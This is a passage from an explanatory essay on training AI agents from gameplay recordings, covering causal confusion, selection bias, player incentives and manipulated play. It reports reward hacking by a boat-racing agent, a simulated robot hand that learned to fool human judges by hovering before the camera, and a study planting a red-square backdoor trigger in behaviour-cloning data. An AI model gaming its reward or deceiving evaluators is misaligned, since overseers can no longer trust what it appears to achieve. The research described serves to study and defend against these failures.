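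Web videos contain things that aren't part of the game, such as live chat, requests to subscribe and progress trackers. Filtering out this footage is fairly cheap. OpenAI's team spent about $320 having people sort 8,800 Minecraft frames, then used the results to train a program that picked out clean footage. Yue and colleagues used a vision-language model to check each video's title, description and thumbnail, then to go through the whole video and cut scenes such as introductions.

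They also found that their training and live software shrank the picture with different functions, so the policy received slightly different images when it played than in training. They switched to the same function for both.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

*NitroGen* covered the on-screen gamepad so that its policy could not read the player's buttons from it. A policy that relied on the gamepad would fail even in a game that showed one, because the gamepad would start with no buttons lit and the policy would copy that and press nothing.

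A gamepad is easy to find and cover, but other giveaways are less obvious. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on video of the dashboard and the road can predict braking from the light, without using any information about pedestrians. It also does well on held-out recordings, because the light works the same way there. Once the model is driving, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so it can't indicate when to start braking.

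The model has treated an effect of the driver's action as its cause, a mistake called causal confusion. de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by printing a symbol for the previous action on the screen in three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same program-generated demonstrations, with and without the symbol. In Pong, the network trained with the symbol predicted held-out actions better but played worse.

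They also cite an earlier driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received a record of the car's past positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A clear sign of this problem is that a model given extra information predicts better but plays worse. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, and the worse policy may even score higher.

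de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which parts of the picture matter by experiment. Suppose n separate factors, such as the light and a pedestrian, describe the scene. Each factor either influences the driver or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, or 1,024 for ten factors. Instead of training a policy for each one, they train a single network,

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where X is the list of factors and G is a list of ones and zeros. The symbol ⊙ means that each factor is multiplied by its one or zero, which hides the factors marked zero. G changes at random during training, so the network learns to act with any combination of factors hidden.

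Different versions of G then control the car, and each earns a total reward. The algorithm uses these rewards to fit a weight to each factor, then tries combinations with high total weight more often. Versions that rely on the brake light drive badly, so the brake light's weight falls. Alternatively, an expert can say what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most, which takes far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

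The method therefore needs either a game that can run and give a score or an expert willing to answer questions, and an archive of old videos provides neither. The method also assumes that software can split the picture into separate factors.

Another approach is to record where players look. A person playing Pong watches the ball, not a number in the corner, so training can push the network to attend to the same places. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) tested this on Atari screens with past actions printed on them, and gaze guidance improved on plain cloning by 571%. A clone that relies on the shortcut may score very little, though, and a 571% increase only raises a score of 10 to 67. *GABRIL* (2025) also reports gains over earlier methods, in Atari and in a driving simulator. Both methods need eye-tracking equipment during play, so they can't repair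 ordinary clips that have already been recorded.

According to Yue and colleagues, larger models and more data also reduce causal confusion. This is plausible for the held-down W key, because a policy that repeats its last action is wrong whenever the player changes course, and a larger set of recordings contains more of those moments. More recordings would not help with a visible gamepad, which shows the correct action in nearly every frame regardless of the size of the dataset.

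### Mixed styles and mixed skill

Two good players can add up to a bad example. Suppose a road forks around a tree. Half the players steer left, recorded as −1, and the other half steer right, recorded as +1. A model that has to predict a single number c, with a penalty equal to the squared error, has an average loss of

½(c + 1)² + ½(c − 1)² = c² + 1

The loss is smallest at c = 0, which means driving straight into the tree. Steering left would have a loss of 2, twice as much, even though half the players did it. Adding more recordings of the same fork doesn't change which value of c has the smallest loss.

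The remedy is to let the model predict several possibilities. If it divides steering into separate directions and gives each a probability, it can put 50% on left, 50% on right and nothing on straight ahead. It then has to stick to its choice, because a policy that draws a new direction 20 times a second may waver in front of the tree until it crashes. *NitroGen* reports that generating 16 actions at a time gave more consistent movement than generating one at a time.

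Predicting each button separately causes a similar problem. Suppose half the players press forward and attack together, and the other half press left and drop. A model that predicts each button separately gives all four a probability of one half. All 16 possible combinations are then equally likely, so seven times in eight the model does something that no player did, including one time in sixteen when it presses nothing. OpenAI's team saw this effect in Minecraft, where such a model often did nothing even though the team had removed every idle frame from its training data. The team switched to predicting most buttons jointly, while Yue and colleagues' model predicts keys one after another, with each prediction depending on the keys before it.

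A model can also learn what distinguishes the players. Park and colleagues note that the same view can lead to different actions, depending on the player's goal. They give their policy both the picture and a description of that goal, and they put more weight on steps that are hard to predict from the picture alone. At the fork, a policy given the goal of reaching the village on the left no longer has to split its probability between the two roads.

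Skill can serve as an input in the same way. If r is the player's rating, the model learns π(a|s, r), the probability of an action given the situation and the rating, and researchers can set r high when the policy plays. This lets weaker players' recordings contribute to training without the policy playing at their level. But the method needs ratings, which web videos often lack, and strong players may never get into some of the situations that weaker players do.

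Training only on the best players leaves much less data. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning StarCraft II from recorded games, found that filtering for quality made its policies generalize less well. The researchers therefore trained on all the games first, then continued with smaller adjustments on top-tier games. The original AlphaStar also learned from human games in this order.

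### Highlights, and the people who are missing

People mostly save the parts of a game they want to show someone. Suppose players who charge three opponents alone win one time in ten, and that they save half of their wins and 1% of their losses. The share of wins among the saved charges is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

A world model that learns from these clips will predict success far too often. For a clone, the problem is that charges will be much more common in the clips than in ordinary play, because hardly anyone saves a clip of staying behind cover.

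Researchers can detect this bias by comparing the win rate in the clips with the win rate in the game's own statistics. If they know how often players save each kind of moment, they can correct for it, in this example by giving each win a weight of 2 and each loss a weight of 100. This correction restores the true proportions, but it relies heavily on the few losses that players saved and doesn't work for moments that nobody saves.

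This selection bias is an obvious concern with clips from Medal, which General Intuition trains on. Medal says that its users will capture over 2.5 billion clips in a year. It plans to use the moments people choose to clip to teach software to make clips automatically. The selection is useful for that purpose, since the software is supposed to learn what people find worth saving, but it is a bias when the clips are used to teach a robot to move around an office. Some people post their failures, so the clips may not flatter players as much as my example suggests.

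Medal describes its training data as uploaded clips and controller overlays, along with actions such as "Player moved forward" and events such as "Goal was scored". It says the actions are not raw key presses, for privacy reasons. These descriptions also avoid the problem of custom controls, since "moved forward" means the same thing whichever key the player uses, but they would lose fine detail, such as how far someone pushed the stick.

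Users can opt in or out at any time in Medal's settings, under "Medal AI". Medal says players own their data, and that opting out has no downsides and removes all of a user's past data. The wording suggests that the setting is on by default, though Medal doesn't say so explicitly. Medal also doesn't say what happens to models already trained on the clips, and deleting a clip doesn't by itself change those models. A clip from a multiplayer game also shows other people's play, but only the uploader controls the setting.

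A dataset can contain many hours of play but cover few people and games. *NitroGen*'s original 71,000 hours of video come from 818 creators, an average of about 87 hours each. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours apiece, so together they make up over a third of the 40,000 hours left after filtering. The team tried to limit this by searching for a variety of games and skill levels, but the dataset still favours action games and games played with a gamepad over strategy and simulation games.

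*GameHorizon Suite* recruited its players directly, but all 100 were experienced, and five of its 21 games make up 51% of the recordings. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* used just two players for each of its modern games, and each player recorded 30 minutes. A model can learn a lot about a game from so few people, but it can't learn how players in general behave. One check is to test the model on players whose recordings were all left out of training. If the test and training frames come from the same people, a model that has picked up their personal habits will look better than it is.

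The data also leave out players who opt out. The effect depends on how many there are and how much they differ from other users. If 5% of users opt out, and they spare a beaten opponent 20 percentage points more often than other users, the remaining data understate the average by one point. Medal doesn't publish how many people opt out, or a breakdown of its users by age or country. People who never record their play probably leave a much larger gap, and no privacy setting would add them to the data. To include them, researchers would have to recruit players at random and record whole sessions, including the dull parts.

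## What goes wrong when points or money are attached to play?

Projects usually pay the players they recruit, and even unpaid players often have a score to chase. A project that learns from play therefore depends on two separate designs, the player incentive and the agent's reward. The player incentive is whatever a person gains by playing in a certain way, such as points, rank, money, fun or standing. A bad player incentive produces misleading recordings however sound the training is, and an agent trained with a bad reward does the wrong thing even if no human data was used.

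### The ESP Game

The ESP Game is an early and well-studied example of the first problem. Von Ahn and Dabbish built it to label pictures on the web, which software of the time could not recognise (*Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, 2004). The game randomly pairs two strangers, who can't communicate, and shows both the same picture. Each types guesses, and when both have typed the same word, they score points and move on to the next picture. They have two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 pictures.

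The picture is the only thing the partners share, so the easiest way for them to match is to type something about it, even though no one tells them to describe it.

People liked playing. In four months, 13,630 players produced about 1.27 million labels, and 33 of them played more than 1,000 games each. A reporter for Science News found it hard to stop and kept hoping to move up the list of top players. The labels were also accurate. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 20 pictures, each with six labels from the game, to 15 people who had never played. On average, these people would have used 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it.

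Players score by predicting what their partner will type, and the most informative label is often a poor prediction. Suppose the picture shows a beagle, a match is worth 100 points, and a partner's first guess is "dog" 80% of the time and "beagle" 15% of the time. Typing "dog" first earns 0.80 × 100 = 80 points on average, while typing "beagle" first earns 15, so even a player who recognises the breed does better with "dog". Once both players have typed it, the game moves on and "beagle" never enters the database. A match on "beagle" would have to be worth about 533 points (80 divided by 0.15) to make it an equally good first guess.

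Von Ahn and Dabbish's tests could not have revealed this, because they measured whether labels were correct. In one test, 15 people typed the six words they thought best described each picture, and the three most common words were always among the game's labels. This is good evidence that the players were describing the pictures, but we would also expect it if they typed the first words anybody would think of.

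### Banned words and predictable labels

Von Ahn and Dabbish knew that players would agree on general words first, so they added taboo words. After a pair agrees on a label, the game bans that word the next time it shows the picture. The list grows with each agreement, and the game displays up to six words. The ban also covers plurals and phrases that contain the word.

In the example, banning "dog" removes the 80% guess. If the partner's other guesses keep their relative chances, "beagle" rises from 15% to 75% (15 out of the remaining 20) and becomes the best thing to type. But the partner may move to another easy word, such as "animal" or "puppy", because most pictures have several obvious words and each ban removes only one.

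The banned words also give players hints. Someone who sees that "sky" and "blue" are banned can type "clouds" without looking at the picture. *Rethinking the ESP Game*, by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, describes a program that did roughly this, using only which labels tend to occur together and never looking at the pictures. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one banned word. A label that a program can guess without seeing the picture adds little information about the picture.

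Weber and colleagues proposed giving more points for less predictable labels. Suppose, for illustration, that a match earns log₂(1/q) points, where q is the probability that such a program gives to the label. If the program gives "dog" a probability of 1/2 and "beagle" 1/50, a match on "dog" earns 1 point and a match on "beagle" earns about 5.6. The partner has an 80% chance of typing "dog" and a 15% chance of typing "beagle", so the expected scores are 0.80 and about 0.85 points, and "beagle" is now slightly better. A wild guess still has a low expected score because the partner almost never types it.

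Game theory gives a similar account of the problem. In Jain and Parkes's *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, each player chooses either low effort, which brings only common words to mind, or high effort, which draws on the whole vocabulary. If players want to finish as many pictures as possible and every match scores the same, low effort is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because rare words won't match a partner who types only common ones. Jain and Parkes found that players could settle on high effort if they preferred to match on rare words, a preference that a different scoring system might create.

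According to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until 2011. That version later gave more points for more specific labels.

Players could also cheat by agreeing online to type "a" for every picture. Random pairing limits the damage, since if 10% of players follow the plan, only 1% of pairs consist of two cheats. Von Ahn and Dabbish also suggested watching for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, which would reveal the plan. The game could then match players with recordings of earlier, honest sessions. It could also require several pairs to agree before accepting a label. These measures work against "a" because honest players don't type it, so they don't help with common labels such as "dog".

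### Foldit and the unrealistic proteins

In the ESP Game, a high score came from labels that were true but dull. Players of Foldit, an online game from the University of Washington, could score highly with proteins that would not have worked. They bend and twist a model of a protein, and in the design puzzles they also choose its building blocks. Software estimates the protein's energy, and lower energy means a higher score because real proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes.

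*De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019) reports that the early high scorers often designed proteins without the compact core that holds a natural protein together. Part of the problem is that the score measures only the energy of the shape on the screen. A real chain folds into that shape only if the shape has lower energy than the alternatives, so a player could score highly with a shape the chain would never adopt.

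The researchers worked out what was wrong with the winning designs and added rules to the score, such as a requirement that enough of the protein be buried inside it. Players adapted, and the researchers revised the game again. They eventually made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable structures.

This repair worked because the researchers had a laboratory test that players could not influence. The players' exploits were useful because they showed where the energy score was weak. People who collect ordinary gameplay rarely have an equivalent test.

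### Filming landmarks for Pokémon Go

Pokémon Go is a phone game in which players walk around the real world to catch creatures. In 2020 its developer, Niantic, began offering in-game items to players who filmed a landmark on the game's map, such as a statue or mural, while walking around it and then uploaded the video.

Niantic uses the scans to build 3D maps. A device can then work out its position by comparing its camera image with the map. In *Building a Large Geospatial Model* (2024), the company reported 10 million scanned locations, more than a million of them ready for use, and about a million new scans a week. It was also working on a single model that could fill in parts of a place nobody had filmed, such as the back of a church, based on similar places. Niantic sold its games business in 2025 and kept the mapping work in a new company, Niantic Spatial. *MIT Technology Review* reported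 in 2026 that Coco Robotics planned to use Niantic Spatial's system to help its delivery robots navigate.

Players earn the items by uploading a scan, whether or not it turns out to be useful, so someone in a hurry can film the pavement or their own hand. Players have described doing this on forums, but these are anecdotes, and there seems to be no published count of junk scans. A place needs several good scans before its map works, so the gap between 10 million scanned places and one million usable ones doesn't show how many scans were junk.

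Junk like this is probably less harmful than the predictable labels in the ESP Game. A video of pavement doesn't match other people's videos of the statue, so software can discard it. Comparing players' submissions catches carelessness well, as long as careless players don't all do the same thing.

### Paying people to play

General Intuition, the start-up that trains on clips from Medal, now supplements that free supply with paid work. GamesBeat describes the company's Nerve platform as a place for data collection and jobs, where people can earn money by playing games or by remotely controlling machines, in simulation and in the real world. Some of the work is giving feedback on the company's models. The company can afford to pay for this work because it has raised more than $650 million, according to *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation for training models* (Takahashi,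 2026).

Paid sessions could correct some of the selection bias in Medal's clips, because an employer can ask for the dull stretches that players don't save. When GamesBeat asked whether the clips were skewed towards victories, chief executive Pim de Witte called that a shallow criticism. He said the company had access to all sorts of data and that it was better to start from a very large dataset than a small one.

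More data doesn't fix a difference in incentives, though. Takahashi quotes de Witte's claim that Medal's players have more simulated accidents in a day than happen across the United States. De Witte presents this as a way to prepare AI for events that are hard to predict. A model can learn from those accidents what a skidding car looks like, if the game's physics are good enough. They are a much poorer guide to how people drive, because a player who crashes loses only a few seconds and may even enjoy it.

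Other companies advertise similar work and reward different things:

- Insights Gaming's *Get Paid to Play Games* offers gift cards worth up to $5 an hour for recordings of games that are hard to find, and less for popular ones such as Valorant. Only approved recordings earn anything. An earlier version of the scheme gave points just for recording, according to Ho (2026), in *Introducing Shards on V3*.
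- Mercor's *Gamers*, a job advertisement, offers $12 to $14 an hour for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in assigned games, with simple instructions to follow.
- micro1's *AAA Gameplay Systems Contributor* pays by the number of successful contributions, each of which follows a detailed briefing.
- Claru's *Game Data Collector* asks people of all skill levels to play normally while software logs every key press and mouse movement.

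Each way of paying players favours a different kind of play. If a company pays $3 per completed mission, a player who takes 15 minutes per mission earns $12 an hour, while one who takes 10 minutes earns $18. Exploring a side street or stopping to think lowers the player's earnings, so the recordings will contain less of both. Under hourly pay, players can take their time without losing money, but they can also play inattentively without losing any. If a company also rejects recordings with too little activity, its players have a reason to keep pressing buttons.

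Sometimes the distortion is deliberate. Claru's *Game Testing Annotator* (2026) calls for the best possible play in some sessions and poor strategies in others, so that the AI sees a wider range of behaviour. This is sensible because skilled play contains few examples of recovering from mistakes. But the instruction must be stored with the recording, because behaviour cloning alone cannot distinguish mistakes players were paid to make from genuine ones.

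### Games that pay the players directly

Play-to-earn games give players money or digital tokens they can sell. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022), in *I made $45 in 6 hours playing a video game blowing up*, earned about $7.50 an hour in Town Star. The best-known example, Axie Infinity, had more than two million daily players in 2021 and lost most of them after its token collapsed in value, so many had evidently come for the income. Records from such a game would show how people behave when they treat play as a job. They would also include bot accounts, since any payment per action attracts automation.

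A more recent example is a shooter, covered in Insider Gaming's *BR1 Infinite*, that promises $10 an hour plus $1 per kill and charges players $1 each time they enter. The outlet reports doubts about whether the offer is genuine. If it is, and if the hourly pay has no further conditions, a player who enters once and hides in a corner for an hour finishes $9 ahead. A player who fights, enters 15 times and makes 12 kills ends the hour with 10 + 12 − 15 = $7. The player who hides earns more, and a policy cloned from that player would learn to sit in corners.

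### Does pay change how people play?

There is little direct evidence from gameplay recordings, and most of what is known comes from puzzles and online tasks. The obvious experiment would be to pay random groups of players different amounts for the same game and compare their recordings. It would not be expensive.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received only a fixed fee for taking part answered about 28 correctly. Those who also received a tiny payment for each correct answer averaged 23. Multiplying that payment by ten raised the average to about 35, and tripling the larger payment made no further difference. Very small payments, such as a few cents in gift cards, may therefore be worse than none.

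In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) paid online workers different amounts to sort pictures and solve word puzzles. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but did not make their work more accurate. This suggests that a company can buy more hours of play by raising its rates, but should not expect better play from the same people.

Both studies counted correct answers but did not measure style, which matters a great deal for cloning. A player can win equally often under two payment schemes but, under one of them, take fewer risks, skip more dialogue or use the same reliable weapon in every fight. A policy trained on the recordings would learn this difference in style, even though it would not show up in the win rate.

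### The boat that went in circles

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a score far more persistently than a person. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, published in 2016 by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets beside the course, not by moving along it.

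OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

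People playing CoastRunners see the same score as the agent, but they understand that it is a race, and most of them try to finish. The score worked tolerably as an incentive for players because they had other motives, but it failed as a reward for the agent, which had nothing else to guide it. Clark and Amodei pointed out that imitating people would avoid the problem in this game, since a clone of ordinary players would head for the finish line.

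Another remedy changes the reward itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, considered bonuses of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before an action, s′ is the one after it, Φ is any score for how promising a situation is, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. They proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policy is best. Let Φ be the distance travelled along the course, and take γ as 1 for simplicity. Moving 100 metres forward earns 100 points and drifting 100 metres back loses them, so a full circle earns exactly nothing. The guarantee only preserves the best policy for the underlying reward, so the designer still has to get that reward right. For a race it can be the finishing position. For building an attractive house, nobody has a formula.

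### Contests without a score

The BASALT contests deliberately used tasks of that kind. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes four, all set in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the style of the village. Each task came with a short description in plain English and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

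If the game scored the waterfall task by counting blocks of flowing water, an agent could get full marks by emptying its bucket on flat ground. The organisers instead showed people two videos of the same task side by side and asked which agent had done better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used for chess players, turned these choices into a ranking. A second contest followed in 2022. Human players ranked well above the submitted agents.

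Comparisons of this kind capture things that a formula misses, such as whether a house fits in with its neighbours. They also have a limit that comes from the mathematics. In a simple rating model, the chance that judges prefer agent A to agent B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the agents' ratings. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every rating changes none of the predictions. A ranking can therefore show that one animal pen is better than another when both have a hole in the fence. Including human players in the comparison helps, because it gives the ratings a familiar reference point, and asking judges whether the task was completed at all helps more.

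Judges also see only what is in the video. If an agent breaks a villager's wall while facing the other way, the damage may never appear on screen. Once people's judgements become a reward for training, an agent can learn to satisfy the judges without doing the task. In related work at OpenAI in 2017, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

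### Four ways to protect the data

Project designers can hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Someone who guesses at random between two options has a 1 in 32 chance of answering five of these checks correctly. Centaur, whose game-like app has people label medical images, scores users against cases that experts have already labelled. Most users earn small amounts, according to MIT's *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI*, yet in a study of lung ultrasound clips their combined labels were about as reliable as those of individual experts.

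Hidden checks are harder to use in gameplay because there is usually no single correct way to do something, such as cross a courtyard. A session could include an instruction with a verifiable result, such as opening the map and walking to a marked door. Following it would show that the player was paying attention and the recorder was working, but not that the player behaved typically in the rest of the session.

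Delayed payment makes cheating more expensive. Let w be the pay for a session, c the value a player puts on the effort of doing it honestly, and d the chance that a reviewer catches a fake. An honest player gains w − c, and a cheat gains (1 − d)w on average. Honesty pays better when d is greater than c/w. If a session pays $6 and honest effort costs the player the equivalent of $3, reviewers have to catch half of all fakes. Now suppose that the company holds back earlier earnings B and cancels them if it catches the player cheating. The condition becomes

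d > c / (w + B)

With $24 held back, catching one fake in ten is enough. The method penalizes honest players when a reviewer rejects their recordings by mistake, and many of them may leave if they have to wait long for their money. It also doesn't address play that is honest but unnatural.

Paying players to agree with experts would solve the beagle problem directly. If a dog expert labels the picture "beagle" nine times in ten, that word is worth 90 points to a player trying to match the expert. Using experts costs more, but they need to label only a random sample if players can't tell which pictures are in it. In gameplay, the same scheme would pay people to play like experts. That is useful for training a skilled agent, though a player who finds a better route than the experts would lose money by taking it. The scheme would be a poor way to study how people in general behave, because it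 pays them to hide how they differ from the experts.

The last option is to pay a flat rate for ordinary play without scoring it, as Claru roughly does by telling players to play normally. A flat rate doesn't favour any style, but it also gives players no reason to try hard. It also leaves in place the game's own points and rankings, which players may care about more than $12 an hour. Hidden checks and some payment for results are probably worth the distortion when the goal is to collect skilled play, because a company can test whether the finished agent wins. A flat rate looks safer for learning what people value, because a player who gets the same money for sparing a beaten opponent as for finishing them off hasn't been paid to choose either. If the company paid a bonus for mercy, it couldn't tell whether the player would have been merciful without it.

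## How can manipulated play corrupt what a system learns?

Manipulated play is play that someone distorts on purpose so that it misrepresents how people would otherwise act. A slow reaction or a badly set score can also spoil a recording, but only by accident. Players cheat or lose deliberately, bots play in a person's place, and a game's operator can change what every player faces. Few of the people responsible are thinking about AI. Cheaters want to win and operators want people to keep playing, but recordings of the distorted play can still end up in training data. Data poisoning is more targeted, because the attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained system misbehave.

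### Cheats, thrown matches and experts in disguise

Two common kinds of cheating software in shooting games are aimbots, which move the crosshair onto an opponent, and wallhacks, which show opponents through walls.

With an aimbot, the view jumps to a target faster than any hand could move it, and a clone trained on that play learns to do the same. This may help if the goal is a strong agent, but it is a fault in one meant to play like a person. Cheats can also make the labels wrong. If the recorder logs the physical mouse while the cheat works inside the game, a frame in which the view swings round will be labeled "mouse still".

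A wallhack does a different kind of damage because the player reacts to something that may not be in the recorded picture. Suppose a cheater aims at a closed door whenever someone is standing behind it, which is 30% of the time. The frames look the same either way, so the policy with the lowest loss aims at the door 30% of the time whether or not anyone is there, and more recordings from the same player won't change that.

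Some players throw matches, or lose on purpose, to drop to a lower rank where they will meet weaker opponents. A model trained to imitate these matches learns bad moves, and a model trained to predict the winner learns from results that misrepresent the players' chances. Suppose players who are trying win from a certain position 80% of the time. If 5% of players throw the match from there, the recorded win rate is 0.95 × 80%, or 76%. An error of four points may not matter much, but it would be far larger in parts of the data where throwing is common, such as matches just before the game assigns new ranks.

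Smurfing, in which experts play on beginner accounts, makes the ratings wrong. This matters for policies that take the player's rating as an input. If experts supply 100 of the 1,000 hours recorded at the lowest rating, a policy set to that rating will choose an expert's action about one time in ten. Smurfing also distorts the real beginners' recordings, since they show people losing to opponents they should never have met.

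Game companies usually announce ban totals, but these are a poor guide to how much manipulated play gets into a dataset. Suppose a company bans 50,000 accounts that had played 20 hours each, or 1% of the game's 100 million recorded hours. If the company catches half of all cheats, and the rest play about as much, another 1% remains. But the announcement would give only the number of banned accounts, so the people assembling the dataset would have to guess the hours played and the catch rate.

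### Bots that never log off

A bot is a program that plays through an account as if it were a person, often to gather items or currency that its owner can sell. Because bots can play around the clock, they can make up a much larger share of the recordings than of the accounts.

Take a game with 1,000 accounts, of which 20, or 2%, are bots that play 20 hours a day. The other 980 belong to people who play for 1.5 hours. The bots produce 400 hours a day and the people 1,470, so the bots supply 400 of 1,870 hours, or about 21%. In general, if a share p of accounts are bots that play b hours a day, and people play h hours, the bots' share of the recordings is

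pb / (pb + (1 − p)h)

Behaviour cloning averages its loss over time steps, so bot play gets 21% of the weight in training. A researcher who picks accounts at random and takes one hour from each would get only about 2% bot play.

Bots can also make a policy look better than it is. Many follow fixed routes, so their actions are easy to predict. If a policy has an average loss of 0.40 on people's actions and 0.02 on bots' actions, and bots supply about a fifth of the data, its overall average loss is about 0.32. That is about 20% lower than its loss on people's actions alone, although the policy is no better at predicting people.

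The 2% in this example is an assumption, and the true figure will vary from game to game. The best evidence on how bots change the way others play comes from a game whose own operator added them.

### What the operator can change

A single update from a game's operator can change how everybody plays. Some games have retention loops, features designed to bring people back, such as a bonus for logging in every day. A recording from such a game may show someone who logged in for two minutes to collect the bonus and didn't want to play.

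Matchmaking, the choice of who plays whom, is harder to see in a recording. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports on a *Management Science* study that found that pairing opponents of similar skill, the industry's standard approach, is not necessarily the best way to keep people playing. Systems that also consider how players respond to recent wins and losses could increase play and reduce the need for bots. Game platforms may be losing millions of player-hours by using the standard approach.

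Suppose the matchmaking software gives anyone who has lost twice in a row an easier opponent, which raises their chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Many players also switch weapons after two losses. The recordings will show players switching weapons and then winning more, and a model could learn that switching helps. The easier opponent caused the improvement, but nothing on the screen shows that the software chose one.

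### AI opponents in PUBG

PUBG: Battlegrounds is a shooter in which dozens of players fight to be the last one alive. By 2020 it had many experienced players, and newcomers who kept losing to them were giving up. The developers began adding AI-controlled opponents to some matches. Players knew that a match could include AI opponents but could not tell during play which opponents were AI, according to the University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends*.

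*Interlopers or Catalysts?*, by Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu, followed 3,798 players from December 2019 to August 2020 and compared those who had met AI opponents with those who had met only people. Players who met AI opponents spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and played 16.7% more matches, according to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026). They also spent 27.7% more time playing with friends. Yang and her colleagues attribute this to confidence: people won more against the weaker opponents, and the wins felt earned because the opponents seemed human.

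The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The estimates in *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”* suggest that the 49.3% is a coefficient of 0.493 from a model of the logarithm of play time, read directly as a percentage. Such a coefficient would normally mean a rise of e^0.493 − 1, or about 64%. Even that conversion is doubtful here, because the researchers warn that percentages from this kind of model are unreliable when many values are zero. Most players seem not to have played in most weeks, since only 37% of the weekly records include a match length. A model better suited to counts gave an increase of 78% in the number of matches, instead of 16.7%.

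The study period also includes the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The main model controls for anything that affected all players in a given week. When the researchers replaced that control with the number of confirmed US cases, the coefficient for play time fell to 0.284 but stayed clearly above zero. Part of the measured effect may also be automatic, because people can't meet an AI opponent without playing. The share of matches played with friends jumped by 34 percentage points in the week players first met an AI opponent, then settled at 8 to 11 points above its earlier level.

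Even by the lower estimates, the operator changed the behaviour being recorded. On average, between about 190,000 and 310,000 people were playing the game at once during those months, so the change affected a great deal of play. Matches became about a fifth shorter. Play increased at every skill level, so there is no obvious group of unaffected players whose recordings could serve as a reference.

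People also took matches with AI opponents less seriously. One player told the researchers that these matches were relaxed and good for trying out weapons and tactics, while every match without AI opponents felt like a serious competition. A clone trained on both kinds of match will mix the two styles unless it can tell the matches apart.

The change also disrupted the common practice of selecting good recordings by keeping the players who eliminate the most opponents. The AI opponents were easy targets. On average they eliminated someone from only 2.7 metres away (in the game's own units), and 92.5% of the players in the study had done so from further away before the change. A count that includes AI opponents therefore overstates a player's skill. Counting only the people eliminated understates it, because a match with AI opponents has fewer people in it. The researchers instead used the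 average distance of a player's eliminations.

The match records show afterwards which opponents were AI, so anyone with access to them can separate the two kinds of match, but someone who has only the video can't. The developers were open about using AI opponents, and players evidently liked it. It causes a problem only for people who later treat the recordings as evidence of how people play against one another.

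### A red square that means "accelerate"

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tested an attack aimed at the trained model itself. They used a simple car-racing game with five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right and do nothing. A program trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. The researchers put a red square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top-left corner of 5% of the frames in which the program accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The square covered about a thousandth of the picture.

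They changed none of the action labels. Each marked frame showed a moment when the demonstrator accelerated, and its label correctly said so, so checking the labels would have found no errors. They then trained ordinary clones on the data and tested them with and without the mark.

| Mark in the training data | Score in normal driving | How often the clone accelerates when the mark appears |
|---|---|---|
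| None | 841 | 30.8% |
| Red square | 839 | 96.5% |
| Patch of fixed random noise | 837 | 80.4% |

The difference between 841 and 839 is about as large as its statistical uncertainty, so the score does not show that anything is wrong.

The attack works because the red square appeared only when the demonstrator accelerated, so it perfectly predicted acceleration. For the same reason, a model can learn to brake when it sees a brake light on the dashboard. That model drives badly from the start, so its designers have a chance to notice the problem. But the red square is absent in normal driving, so the attacked clone drives well until someone shows it the square.

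Marking many more frames eventually made the attack easier to notice, because the clone's normal score fell. That score held up until 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames carried the mark, and collapsed when all of them did. One likely reason is that the clone then had no example of accelerating without the mark.

The timing of the mark made a large difference. When Kalra and colleagues showed the red square at 100 random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does little harm. They then chose moments with the help of the policy's entropy, a measure of how undecided it is:

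H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

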